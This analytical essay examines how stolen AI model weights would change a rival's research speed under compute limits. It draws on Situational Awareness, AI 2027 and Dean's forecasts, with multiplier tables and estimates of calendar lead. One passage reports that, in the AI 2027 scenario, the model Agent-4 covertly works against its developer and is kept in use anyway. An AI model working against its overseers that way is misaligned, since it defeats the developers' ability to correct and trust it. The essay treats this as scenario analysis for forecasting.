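# Stolen AI model weights and the research speed of a rival with less compute

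## What a stolen model gives a rival and what it does not

Stealing an AI model's weights means copying the file that makes up the trained model without the owner's consent. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to any input, and a leading model has so many that the file takes up terabytes. A developer trains a model by starting with random weights and adjusting them over months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the finished file can then run the model.

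Model theft is central to several forecasts of advanced AI. In these forecasts, a follower with a weaker model and fewer chips steals the model of the leader, the developer with the best model, and uses it for AI research. Whether the follower then catches up depends on what a model contributes to research and how much of that contribution remains with fewer chips.

The American research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on compute (processing power), data and better algorithms. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of those inputs to reproduce such a model, but a thief needs only the weights, chips to run the model on, and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might infer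 from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

Stolen weights give a rival nearly everything it needs to get a few answers from the model. Automated research also requires enough chips to run a great many copies around the clock and test the resulting ideas.

### Where the chips go

The three uses of compute that matter here are training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model. Inference is running a finished model, so inference compute limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. In experiments, researchers train and evaluate small models to test ideas for better training methods, so experiment compute limits how many ideas they can test. All three draw on the same stock of chips, as does serving paying customers.

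*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how a leading AI company divides its stock of chips and how that division would change as AI took over research. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Chips are measured in H100-equivalents, and one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

| Use of compute | 2024 | Late 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
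| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI models as researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

The row for experiments stands out. Once AI supplies abundant research labour, there are more ideas than chips to test them. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6 per cent for the same reason, since running more of them would leave less compute for experiments.

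Evidence from real companies suggests that experiments took a large share of compute well before 2027. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These categories don't match Dean's exactly, but Dean's figure of 4 per cent for experiments in 2024 looks low by comparison.

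### The AI R&D progress multiplier

The forecasts express AI's contribution to research as a single number. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, calls this number the AI R&D progress multiplier. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for all parts of research, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

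The multiplier covers only better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to these and the other half to growing compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought, assumes the same split. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore speeds up overall AI progress by only about 25 per cent, because the half that comes from compute continues at its usual rate. At a multiplier of 10, *AI 2027* puts the overall speedup at about 5.

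The multiplier also measures only relative speed, not how far research can go. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if the humans would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, the AI-assisted researchers would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, formally defines the multiplier. It compares two versions of the leading project, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic work and one that is forbidden to, with no significant growth in compute in either. If the first makes as much progress in one week as the second makes in N weeks, the multiplier is N.

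The appendix to AI 2027 calculates every company's research multiplier using the human workforce and compute supply projected for OpenBrain. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing staff whom AI had made redundant. Taken literally, though, this rule ignores the follower's shortage of chips, so DeepCent with a stolen OpenBrain model would have the same multiplier as OpenBrain. The scenario does not apply the rule that way, because DeepCent works more slowly with a stolen model. It attributes this mostly to DeepCent's lack of compute. To compare two rivals, it is more sensible to measure both against the leader's pace without AI, using what the follower achieves on the chips it actually has.

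### How compute sets research speed

Without theft, a rival with less compute trains a weaker model, which gives it a smaller research speedup.

The first link is about as well established as anything in the field, and actual gaps in compute are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A developer with a tenth of the chips can make up some of the difference with cleverness, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up all of it.

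A rival that steals a model gets one it could not have trained itself, and the model is just as good however few chips the rival owns. In *AI 2027*, China could speed up its research by nearly 50 per cent if it stole OpenBrain's early model Agent-1, almost the same speedup that OpenBrain gets from it.

But compute also acts on research directly, and theft leaves that part alone. Write the multiplier as

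m = f(model quality, inference compute, experiment compute)

and a theft raises the first term to the leader's level. The other two stay where the follower's own chips put them. Earlier models of AI progress had much the same shape. As AI Futures (2025) describe them, the share of research tasks that AI can do, the compute for running that AI and the compute for experiments together fix how much effort goes into research.

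A rival with fewer chips has less compute for inference, so it can run fewer copies of the stolen model or must run them more slowly. The definitions in these forecasts already include this limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland count a model as a "superhuman coder" only if 5 per cent of a company's compute can run 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The same weights might therefore meet the definition at the leading company but not at a rival with less compute.

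Experiment compute is the harder limit to overcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders speed up the writing of research code about 100-fold, but they forecast that research as a whole goes only about 5 times faster, because someone still has to decide what to try, wait while it runs and work out what the result means. Much of the gain comes from wasting less compute, since the AI catches bugs before a run begins, stops hopeless runs early and finds smaller experiments that answer the same question. A rival with the stolen model gets these savings too, so it can do somewhat more with the experiment compute it has, but the model doesn't give it any more compute.

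How much does a shortage of experiment compute hurt? Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 60 per cent of their current pace with a tenth of the compute. They mark this down to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, whose work leans more on compute. Extending the guess to other cases, a cut in compute by a factor of k reduces the pace to

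0.4^(log₁₀ k)

of what it was. For k = 30 that is about 26 per cent, though Kokotajlo and Lifland give it as 22. Now imagine that every researcher at a company thinks and works 30 times faster while the chips stay the same. Each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, and research speeds up by 30 × 0.26, or nearly 8 times (about 7 with their figure). The logic is sound, but the 0.4 in it comes from six answers and a downward adjustment, which is thin support for a number that largely decides how badly a chip shortage hurts the follower.

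A theft does ease the two remaining limits in one way, since the follower no longer has to train that model itself and can move the chips to inference or experiments. If the final training run would have taken between a tenth and a quarter of its research compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the theft adds roughly 10 to 30 per cent to the compute for its other work. This helps the follower but is far too little to close a tenfold gap.

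### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A developer's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, are also worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish these secrets from weights by how a thief can use them. Stolen weights provide a working model that the thief can use immediately, without further research. Algorithmic secrets offer what the researchers call a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply them to one generation of models after another.

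Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have greatly improved every language model it trained from then on. Such a technique is of little use, though, without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a follower that understood a leader's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

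In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would not have done much for China, while stealing algorithmic secrets would be worth as much as having a cluster of chips ten or more times larger. That estimate depends on his expectation that American developers would be years ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress equivalent to about a threefold gain in compute each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain corresponds to about two years of progress, and a rival only six months behind would gain the equivalent of about 1.7 times its compute by catching up on the secrets.

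Stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and a follower can go on training a stolen model. The follower may also have many of the leader's secrets already. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, puts the most important secrets of any one month at about ten kilobytes of text and counts the theft of one kilobyte as a success. The weights take up about two terabytes. Dean estimates that around a thousand employees at a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. *AI 2027* accordingly has DeepCent picking up secrets all along and stealing the weights of a leading model only once. That theft adds a model to know-how that has already leaked. Without the leaked know-how, the follower would have a model that it could run but could not easily improve.

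### Calendar lead and research gap

People usually state a lead in months. *Security Forecast*, for instance, puts China's best developers around six months behind the American ones "in calendar time". This calendar lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. It works well while everyone does research at about the same speed, but it can mislead when AI is speeding up research, because the amount of progress made in a month is no longer fixed. The research gap measures the same distance in months of work at human-only speed.

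If the follower is two months behind on the calendar and the leader worked at human speed during that time, the research gap is two months. If the leader worked at 10 times human speed throughout, the gap is 20 months of human-speed research.

If both sides continue, the leader does research 10 times faster than humans could and the follower five times faster. The follower then needs four months to cover the 20 months of research that separate it from the leader's present position. By that time, the leader's calendar lead has doubled to four months, and the research gap has grown from 20 months to 40.

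Suppose instead that a stolen model raises the follower's multiplier from 5 to 8. The follower then covers the 20 months of progress in two and a half months, so the lead grows to two and a half months instead of four. At a multiplier of 10, the lead would stay at two months. It would shrink only if the multiplier rose above 10, and a follower with the same model and fewer chips has no obvious way to achieve that.

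A rival that steals the leader's newest model can run a model as good as the leader's as soon as the copy works, but it may still be many months of research behind in what it knows how to build.

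## Situational Awareness: theft just before AI research is automated

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of human experts at a computer, by about 2027. One of its first jobs would be AI research, where it would build better AI that would do better research in turn. He calls this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and he expected it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within about a year.

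In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just before the intelligence explosion, in which China or another adversary steals the weights of the first model that can do an AI researcher's job. Even from far behind, China could then immediately automate its own research and start its own intelligence explosion. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he writes.

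He never sets the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. By 2027 or 2028 an American company will have a model that can do the whole job of an AI researcher.
2. Many copies of that model will make algorithms improve about ten times faster, which is enough to reach superintelligence in a year or so.
3. A rival that has the weights has everything it needs to do the same.
4. American companies cannot keep the weights from a determined state.
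5. China can therefore start its own explosion at nearly the same time, and the American lead disappears.

Aschenbrenner argues at length for most of this, but he supports the claim that the weights are enough by comparing their theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Unlike a stolen bomb, which is ready to use, a stolen model can do only as much research as the thief's chips allow.

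### The chips behind the tenfold speedup

Aschenbrenner works out this dependence himself in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the series. He expects tens of millions of A100s by 2027. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, and he counts an H100 as two to three of them. At 2024 prices, an hour on an A100 cost about a dollar, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the fleet could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments and arrives at 100 million automated researchers.

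The number of automated researchers scales with the number of chips. A thief with the same weights and a tenth as many chips would get 10 million researchers, still far more than any company employs, so labour would not limit the thief's research.

Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck to an intelligence explosion. The automated workforce he imagines is several hundred thousand times larger than the few hundred researchers at a leading company in 2024, yet he expects research to go only about ten times faster. Even that gain has to come from wasting less compute, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of superhuman coders. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He estimates that the leader could run 100,000 experiments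 a year, each the size of GPT-4's training. A thief with the same methods and a tenth of the cluster could run 10,000.

When Aschenbrenner turns to theft, though, he puts no such limit on the rival.

He came closest to discussing one in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), released with the essays. In the scenario they discussed, American companies put a quarter of their compute in the Gulf, and the host governments seize it and steal the weights. The companies then have three times as much compute as the governments. Patel asked why the ratio would matter if an intelligence explosion only needs enough AI researchers to start. Aschenbrenner answered that 33 million extremely smart scientists could do a lot, perhaps enough to build terrible biological weapons, and that a threefold advantage "isn't actually that much".

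This argument treats compute as a threshold. That makes sense for weapons, since a state that invents one a few months late still has it. But in a race, the two sides are competing over those few months.

Aschenbrenner's numbers can be used to estimate how many months a shortage of chips might delay a thief. If America gets his tenfold speedup, it covers ten years of human-speed research in 12 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute work at 40 per cent of the pace. On that guess, a thief with a third of America's chips would get a speedup of about 6.5 and need between 18 and 19 months, while a thief with a tenth would get a speedup of 4 and need 30 months. This assumes that both thieves start with the same model and know-how as America, so the whole delay comes from having fewer chips. The 40 per cent figure is shaky, and a real intelligence explosion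 would not run at a constant speed, but the figure would have to be very different for America's lead to disappear.

### Could China have enough chips?

Aschenbrenner's better answer is that China might not be short of compute. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on competition with China, the Chinese plan is to outbuild America and steal the algorithms or, better still, the weights. China can already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation Nvidia used for the A100. He estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B, which uses this technology, gives a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips. He thinks China could accept this because fabrication is a small part of a data centre's cost.

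Electricity matters more to Aschenbrenner. The trillion-dollar cluster he expects around 2030 would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of what America generates. China had added generating capacity about equal to America's total in a decade.

A large Chinese buildout of computing power could make the stolen weights enough, but only if it began years before the theft. Aschenbrenner says in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that it can take a year to get chips and much longer to secure power, land and permits. An explosion that lasts a year would be mostly over before a new data centre opened, so the thief would have to run it on the chips it owned on the day of the theft, plus whatever it had already started building. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how many 7-nanometre chips China can make. He also thinks the Chinese government has not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so it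 may lack the reason to start building that early.

*AI 2027*, published ten months later, keeps the theft but has a shortage of chips slow the thief down.

China might also make up ground without extra chips by being reckless. Aschenbrenner expects America to slow down for safety, and for regulation he considers unreasonable, while China races ahead. On the figures above, a thief with a third of the compute could nearly catch up if America paused for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

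*Situational Awareness* accepts that America might stay just ahead even after a theft, but argues that a lead of one or two months would leave no room to get safety right, whereas one or two years would be enough. It calls for enough slack to spend, say, six extra months making sure that superintelligence does what people want. This argument is more modest and more convincing than the claim that the lead would vanish, but it also depends on how much compute the thief has. A thief with as much compute as America would leave no slack, one with a third as much would leave about six months, and one with a tenth as much would leave a year and a half.

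Aschenbrenner also worries that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same model weights. They could not win a compute race, but they might have enough chips to use the stolen model to design new weapons.

### The academics who have no chips

The best objection to his tenfold figure came from his friend James Bradbury, and *From AGI to Superintelligence* reports it fairly. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies do most of the important work. That would be surprising if extra researchers sped up progress so much. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have the compute.

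Academics are in much the same position as the thief, with plenty of talent and few chips. Aschenbrenner argues that there are fewer good academics than there seem to be, that most of them worked on the wrong problems, and that automated researchers would think far faster than any professor. He adds that academics don't know the unpublished details of how the leading companies train models, so academic results are hard to use. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without getting far ahead of it.

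If the DeepMind rumour is true, it suggests that a developer can keep up despite having fewer chips, which would help a thief. A thief who has only the weights, however, would be at a disadvantage without the unpublished details.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that running AI researchers leaves less compute for experiments. It concludes that if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best humans, a company short of experiment compute should run no copies at all. The same applies to a rival that steals the weights, and if the rival has less compute, any given number of copies uses a larger share of it.

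Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a more optimistic view of how far research can go on fixed hardware. It concludes there is a good chance that compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages. In that case, a shortage of chips for experiments might not slow the thief much at first, though the thief would still run fewer copies of the model.

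Patel doubted the intelligence explosion for reasons that have little to do with chips. He said the world has perhaps a hundred times as many researchers as a century ago, yet progress is not a hundred times faster. He added that companies struggle to manage thousands of people, and that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Aschenbrenner agreed that ideas get harder to find, but replied that copies of one model need no separate training and can share what they learn. If Patel is right, both sides move more slowly, and the thief has time to build data centres.

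### Why secrets came first

In 2024 Aschenbrenner was more worried about losing algorithmic secrets than weights. The weights worth stealing did not exist yet, but researchers were already developing the methods to train them, and a company could lose those methods years before it had AGI. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He also wanted work on protecting weights to start immediately, but only because it would take years.

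Aschenbrenner had in mind a breakthrough that would get developers past the "data wall" he describes in *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up copy of much of the public internet held only about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps only for a while. To get further, developers needed models that could learn from their own attempts at problems, as the Go program AlphaGo became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. A country without this method could not get past the wall, however many chips it had.

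Patel asked why Chinese researchers couldn't think of the idea themselves if it was simple enough to write on a napkin. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, but gave the German atomic bomb project as an example. A faulty measurement had convinced German physicists that graphite would not work in a reactor. Enrico Fermi had the correct result but kept it secret, and the Germans pursued the wrong approach. Patel replied that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Aschenbrenner thought that even six months would matter enormously once an intelligence explosion was under way.

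Events have favoured Patel's view of the data wall. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through problems at length, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, and published its training method. In an early version of R1, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether leaks helped DeepSeek. Either way, the method gave America a lead of about four months, after which anyone could read how to do it.

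Patel also doubted that stealing code would capture a great researcher's intuition, and pointed out that China would have to adapt everything to different chips. Aschenbrenner replies in a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail* that Chinese developers already have the engineering skill to train large models, and that the rest of the recipe could be explained in an hour's phone call. He could give an even better reply about an automated researcher, because its intuition would be in the weights. This is a good reason to think that weights become more valuable as AGI approaches.

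### The 2027 date and the forecasts so far

Trent Kannegieter disputed the timetable in *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, August 2024). He argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. An AI researcher that based each experiment on made-up results from the last one would soon be useless. He also feared that leaders who believed they were in a three-year race for survival could convince themselves that almost any action was justified.

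Even if AGI came ten years later than Aschenbrenner expects, the weights could still be stolen just before it arrived. The delay would give America more time to secure the weights and China more time to build the chips to run them.

Later results have gone against Kannegieter's claim about reasoning. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. Dubach's scorecard from May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, lists scores of 88.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

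Aschenbrenner's forecasts about industry have mostly been accurate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned around $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, roughly on his trend for AI investment even if some of it went to things other than AI. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, doubted that the money and electricity would be available. He said that power would become the tightest constraint, and Dubach reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. Individual clusters grew more slowly than he expected. In mid-2025 xAI's Colossus, one of the largest, was expanding from 100,000 chips to 200,000, while his trend implied about 300,000.

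*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports his pessimism about security. Its investigators found severe vulnerabilities at the leading developers and found that American data centres rely on Chinese-made parts.

His forecast of 100 million automated researchers looks harder to meet, because one developer would need about 30 million A100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or fewer than 12 million A100s by his conversion. If that stock doubled in 2026 and again in 2027, the three companies would have up to 48 million A100s. Unless one company held most of them, even the leader would have well under 30 million.

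## AI 2027: the theft of Agent-2 and the race after it

*AI 2027* first mentions theft in its account of early 2026, a year before China's first large theft. It estimates there that Agent-1's weights could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent, almost as much as they speed up OpenBrain's, even though China has far fewer chips.

The scenario gives no calculation to show that Agent-1 can speed up Chinese research by about the same proportion as OpenBrain's. This is plausible because Agent-1 is weak, and resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Humans still decide what to study and how to test it, and giving each of them an assistant doesn't take many chips. China's shortage of compute slows its research with or without Agent-1, so the shortage need not reduce the proportional gain.

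The 50 per cent gain is relative to research that uses no AI, but China has models of its own. Dean puts the leading Chinese developer's multiplier at 1.15 at the end of 2025, so a rise to 1.5 is a gain of about 30 per cent.

### The theft in February 2027

In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Chinese spies constantly pass on algorithmic secrets, but China's weaker models are less help in finding new algorithms, and DeepCent is losing ground. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent, with nearly half of China's AI compute and most of its new chips. The government also plans to steal a model, which it expects to manage only once because OpenBrain would tighten security afterwards.

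OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027. The latest version of Agent-1 doubles the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best humans at designing and running experiments, but about three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are better at judging which experiments are worth running.

China steals Agent-2's weights in February. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little immediate harm, because DeepCent has moved much of its work to a site with no outside connections.

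DeepCent can't use Agent-2 at full strength straight away. It has about half of OpenBrain's processing power, spread over a larger number of weaker chips of several makes. These are hard to connect efficiently, and the code that runs on them is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. But fixing these problems mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 can do. Within a month or so, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. The theft therefore removes part of DeepCent's apparent hardware disadvantage, although it still has only about half of OpenBrain's processing power.

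DeepCent falls considerably further behind during that month. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day with data that the previous day's version produced, so the stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately. In March, when DeepCent has barely got Agent-2 working properly, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder that raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 4.

### Two months behind in August

OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. By August DeepCent has tested Agent-2, deployed it and trained it further, and has a multiplier of 10. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent two months behind and has it working at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. (Ten is two-fifths of 25, so "half" is a little generous.)

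A thief with Agent-2's weights and no further leaks would probably have been slower than DeepCent, which reaches a tenfold speedup in August with a descendant of Agent-2. The original Agent-2 gave OpenBrain only a threefold speedup when it was new, and OpenBrain needed major algorithmic breakthroughs and a new model to reach tenfold. But a spy at OpenBrain kept sending secrets after the theft, and China learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American investigators caught the spy. From August, DeepCent has to train its own models without a source inside OpenBrain, and America has tightened its export controls on chips. AI 2027 predicts that the gap will grow.

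The two-month lead matters most to the story in September. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, with a multiplier of about 50, and its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The researchers want to stop using it. The argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government officials votes to keep using Agent-4, and by November DeepCent is three months behind. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, with a safer model that speeds it up 20-fold. By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain goes ahead again only after the President gives it most of its five main American competitors' chips, which leaves it with five times as much compute as DeepCent. In February 2028, AI speeds up research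 200-fold at OpenBrain and 150-fold at DeepCent.

So the thief catches up in only one of the two endings, because OpenBrain stops to make its AI safe. This fits well with Aschenbrenner's more modest argument that a theft does its damage by making a pause too risky for the leader.

### The multipliers and the sabotage

Dean follows the ending in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down, giving multipliers for both sides and estimating how much each slows the other through sabotage.

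| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Slowdown of OpenBrain | Slowdown of DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1.02 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1% | 2% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 2% | 3% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 3% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 40% |

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 between December 2026 and April 2027. Over those four months, DeepCent's research speed rises only from 75 to 80 per cent of OpenBrain's, but OpenBrain's own research multiplier more than doubles, so DeepCent would have fallen well behind without the stolen model. DeepCent then falls to 40 per cent of OpenBrain's speed in August and 20 per cent in December.

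The multipliers already include the sabotage, so subtracting it again would count it twice. As an example, Dean says OpenBrain's August multiplier would have been 27.78 instead of 25 without China's sabotage. That implies a 10 per cent slowdown, but the table has China slowing OpenBrain by only 3 per cent in August. OpenBrain slows DeepCent by 10 per cent, so the example probably uses the wrong side's figure. With 3 per cent, OpenBrain's multiplier without sabotage would have been about 25.8.

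Sabotage has little effect until the last few months of 2027. If the December figures work the same way, DeepCent would have had a multiplier of about 333 without American attacks, and OpenBrain about 1,053 without Chinese ones. OpenBrain would have been about three times as fast as DeepCent rather than five times.

The 40 per cent is a guess, but Dean ties it to a measure of how good each side's AI is at hacking. The measure is the length of the tasks the AI can complete half the time, in hours of work for a team of five experts. Ten people polled at a workshop thought America would need a roughly 23-fold advantage on a similar measure to gain an extra month of lead within three months. OpenBrain's advantage is 4-fold in August and 50-fold in December. A leader that pulls ahead in research therefore gets better at slowing its rival, which widens the lead further.

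The theft in AI 2027 also leads both sides to attack each other more aggressively, and DeepCent suffers more from the attacks. It has to isolate its staff and computers so thoroughly that it loses some of the speedup it gained from the stolen weights.

### Adding up the research

The totals below add up these months of faster research to estimate how far apart the two companies are. *AI 2027* doesn't give these totals, so they are reconstructed from Dean's multipliers. They also assume that the stolen model and the leaked secrets bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain in April 2027, and that each multiplier grows exponentially between the dates in the table.

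If a multiplier grows exponentially from a to b over T months, the research done in that time, in months at human-only speed, is

T × (b − a) / ln(b/a)

Between April and August, OpenBrain does 4 × 20 / ln 5, or about 50 months of research, and DeepCent does 4 × 6 / ln 2.5, or about 26. OpenBrain reaches 26 months of research about 1.2 months before the August date, which is its lead in calendar time.

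From August to December OpenBrain adds another 1,057 months and DeepCent another 254.

| Since April 2027 | OpenBrain's research | DeepCent's research | Research gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August | 50 months | 26 months | 24 months | 1.2 months |
| By December | 1,107 months | 280 months | 827 months (69 years) | 1.6 months |

DeepCent ends the year 69 years of human-speed research behind, and also about seven weeks behind.

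The assumption of exponential growth fits the scenario well until August. It implies multipliers for OpenBrain of 4 in March and 11 in June, compared with 4 and 10 in the scenario. After August it overestimates the multipliers, giving 63 in September and 158 in October, while the scenario gives Agent-4 multipliers of 50 and about 70. Using the scenario's figures for those two months cuts the final research gap to about 47 years and the final calendar lead to about one month. Removing the sabotage from the original calculation similarly shortens the lead, from 1.6 months to 1.2.

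These leads are a little shorter than the two months that *AI 2027* gives for August. The two months may come from comparing multipliers, since DeepCent's is 10 in August and OpenBrain's was 10 in June. DeepCent's multiplier is lower partly because it has fewer chips, so this comparison overstates how far behind it is in knowledge.

DeepCent may instead have been behind OpenBrain in April. If OpenBrain's lead was two months in August, DeepCent would have been about three months behind in April, where OpenBrain was in January. This starting point is more believable than parity, because OpenBrain first had Agent-2 in January and DeepCent got its copy to run well shortly before April.

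The three-month lead in November is harder to explain, because Dean's multipliers put DeepCent about a month and a half behind by then. To be three months behind, DeepCent would have to average a speedup of only about 11 between August and November, when its multiplier is supposed to climb from 10 to around 95. The story may be comparing finished models, since OpenBrain has just deployed Agent-5 and DeepCent has nothing like it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a later defence of the scenario, gives a looser figure, with China three to six months behind through 2028. DeepCent never takes the lead in either the multipliers or the story while OpenBrain keeps going, but OpenBrain's November lead is about twice as long in the story.

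### The same race without the theft

If the theft fails, DeepCent is still six months behind in April, and its multiplier rises from 1.5 then to 3 in August. This is roughly OpenBrain's path six months late, slightly reduced because DeepCent has fewer chips. In those four months DeepCent does 4 × 1.5 / ln 2, or about 9 months of research, a third of what it does with the stolen model.

By Dean's figures, DeepCent also starts in April about 17 months of research behind OpenBrain, because OpenBrain did that much research in the previous six months. By August the gap is 17 + 50 − 9, or 58 months.

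| Position in August 2027 | Research gap | Calendar lead | Time to close the gap if OpenBrain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, DeepCent level in April | 24 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| Theft, DeepCent three months behind in April | 34 months | 2 months | 3.4 months |
| No theft, DeepCent six months behind in April | 58 months | 6.1 months | 19 months |

If the theft brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain in April, it reduces the research gap in August by about 34 months. Half of this reduction comes from the jump to OpenBrain's April position and half from DeepCent's faster research afterwards. If DeepCent is still three months behind in April, the theft reduces the August gap by about 24 months. In both cases, it cuts OpenBrain's calendar lead from six months to one or two.

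The last column shows how long OpenBrain could stop work in August before DeepCent caught up, if DeepCent's multiplier stayed at its August level. OpenBrain could stop for more than a year and a half without the theft, but only about three months with it. Both figures are too high, because DeepCent would keep speeding up while it closed the gap. If its multiplier kept growing, at the rate Dean forecasts with the theft and at the April to August rate without it, the figure with the theft (top row) would fall to under a month and a half and the figure without it (bottom row) to about eight and a half months. A developer that stopped for two months to investigate a suspicious model would easily keep its lead without the theft, but would risk losing it with the theft.

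This comparison probably overstates the effect of the theft. Part of DeepCent's multiplier of 10 comes from the secrets it learned after February, and it would still have had its spy without the stolen weights. If those secrets had given it a multiplier of 4 or 5 by August without the weights, instead of 3, the theft would account for less of the difference.

### Why the calendar lead stays so short

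In December DeepCent has done a quarter as much research since April as OpenBrain, and yet it trails by only seven weeks. OpenBrain did the other three-quarters in those seven weeks. Its multiplier grows 40-fold between August and December, which means that it doubles about every 23 days. When research grows this quickly, nearly all of it is recent, and the calendar lead is roughly

doubling time × log₂(leader's research / follower's research)

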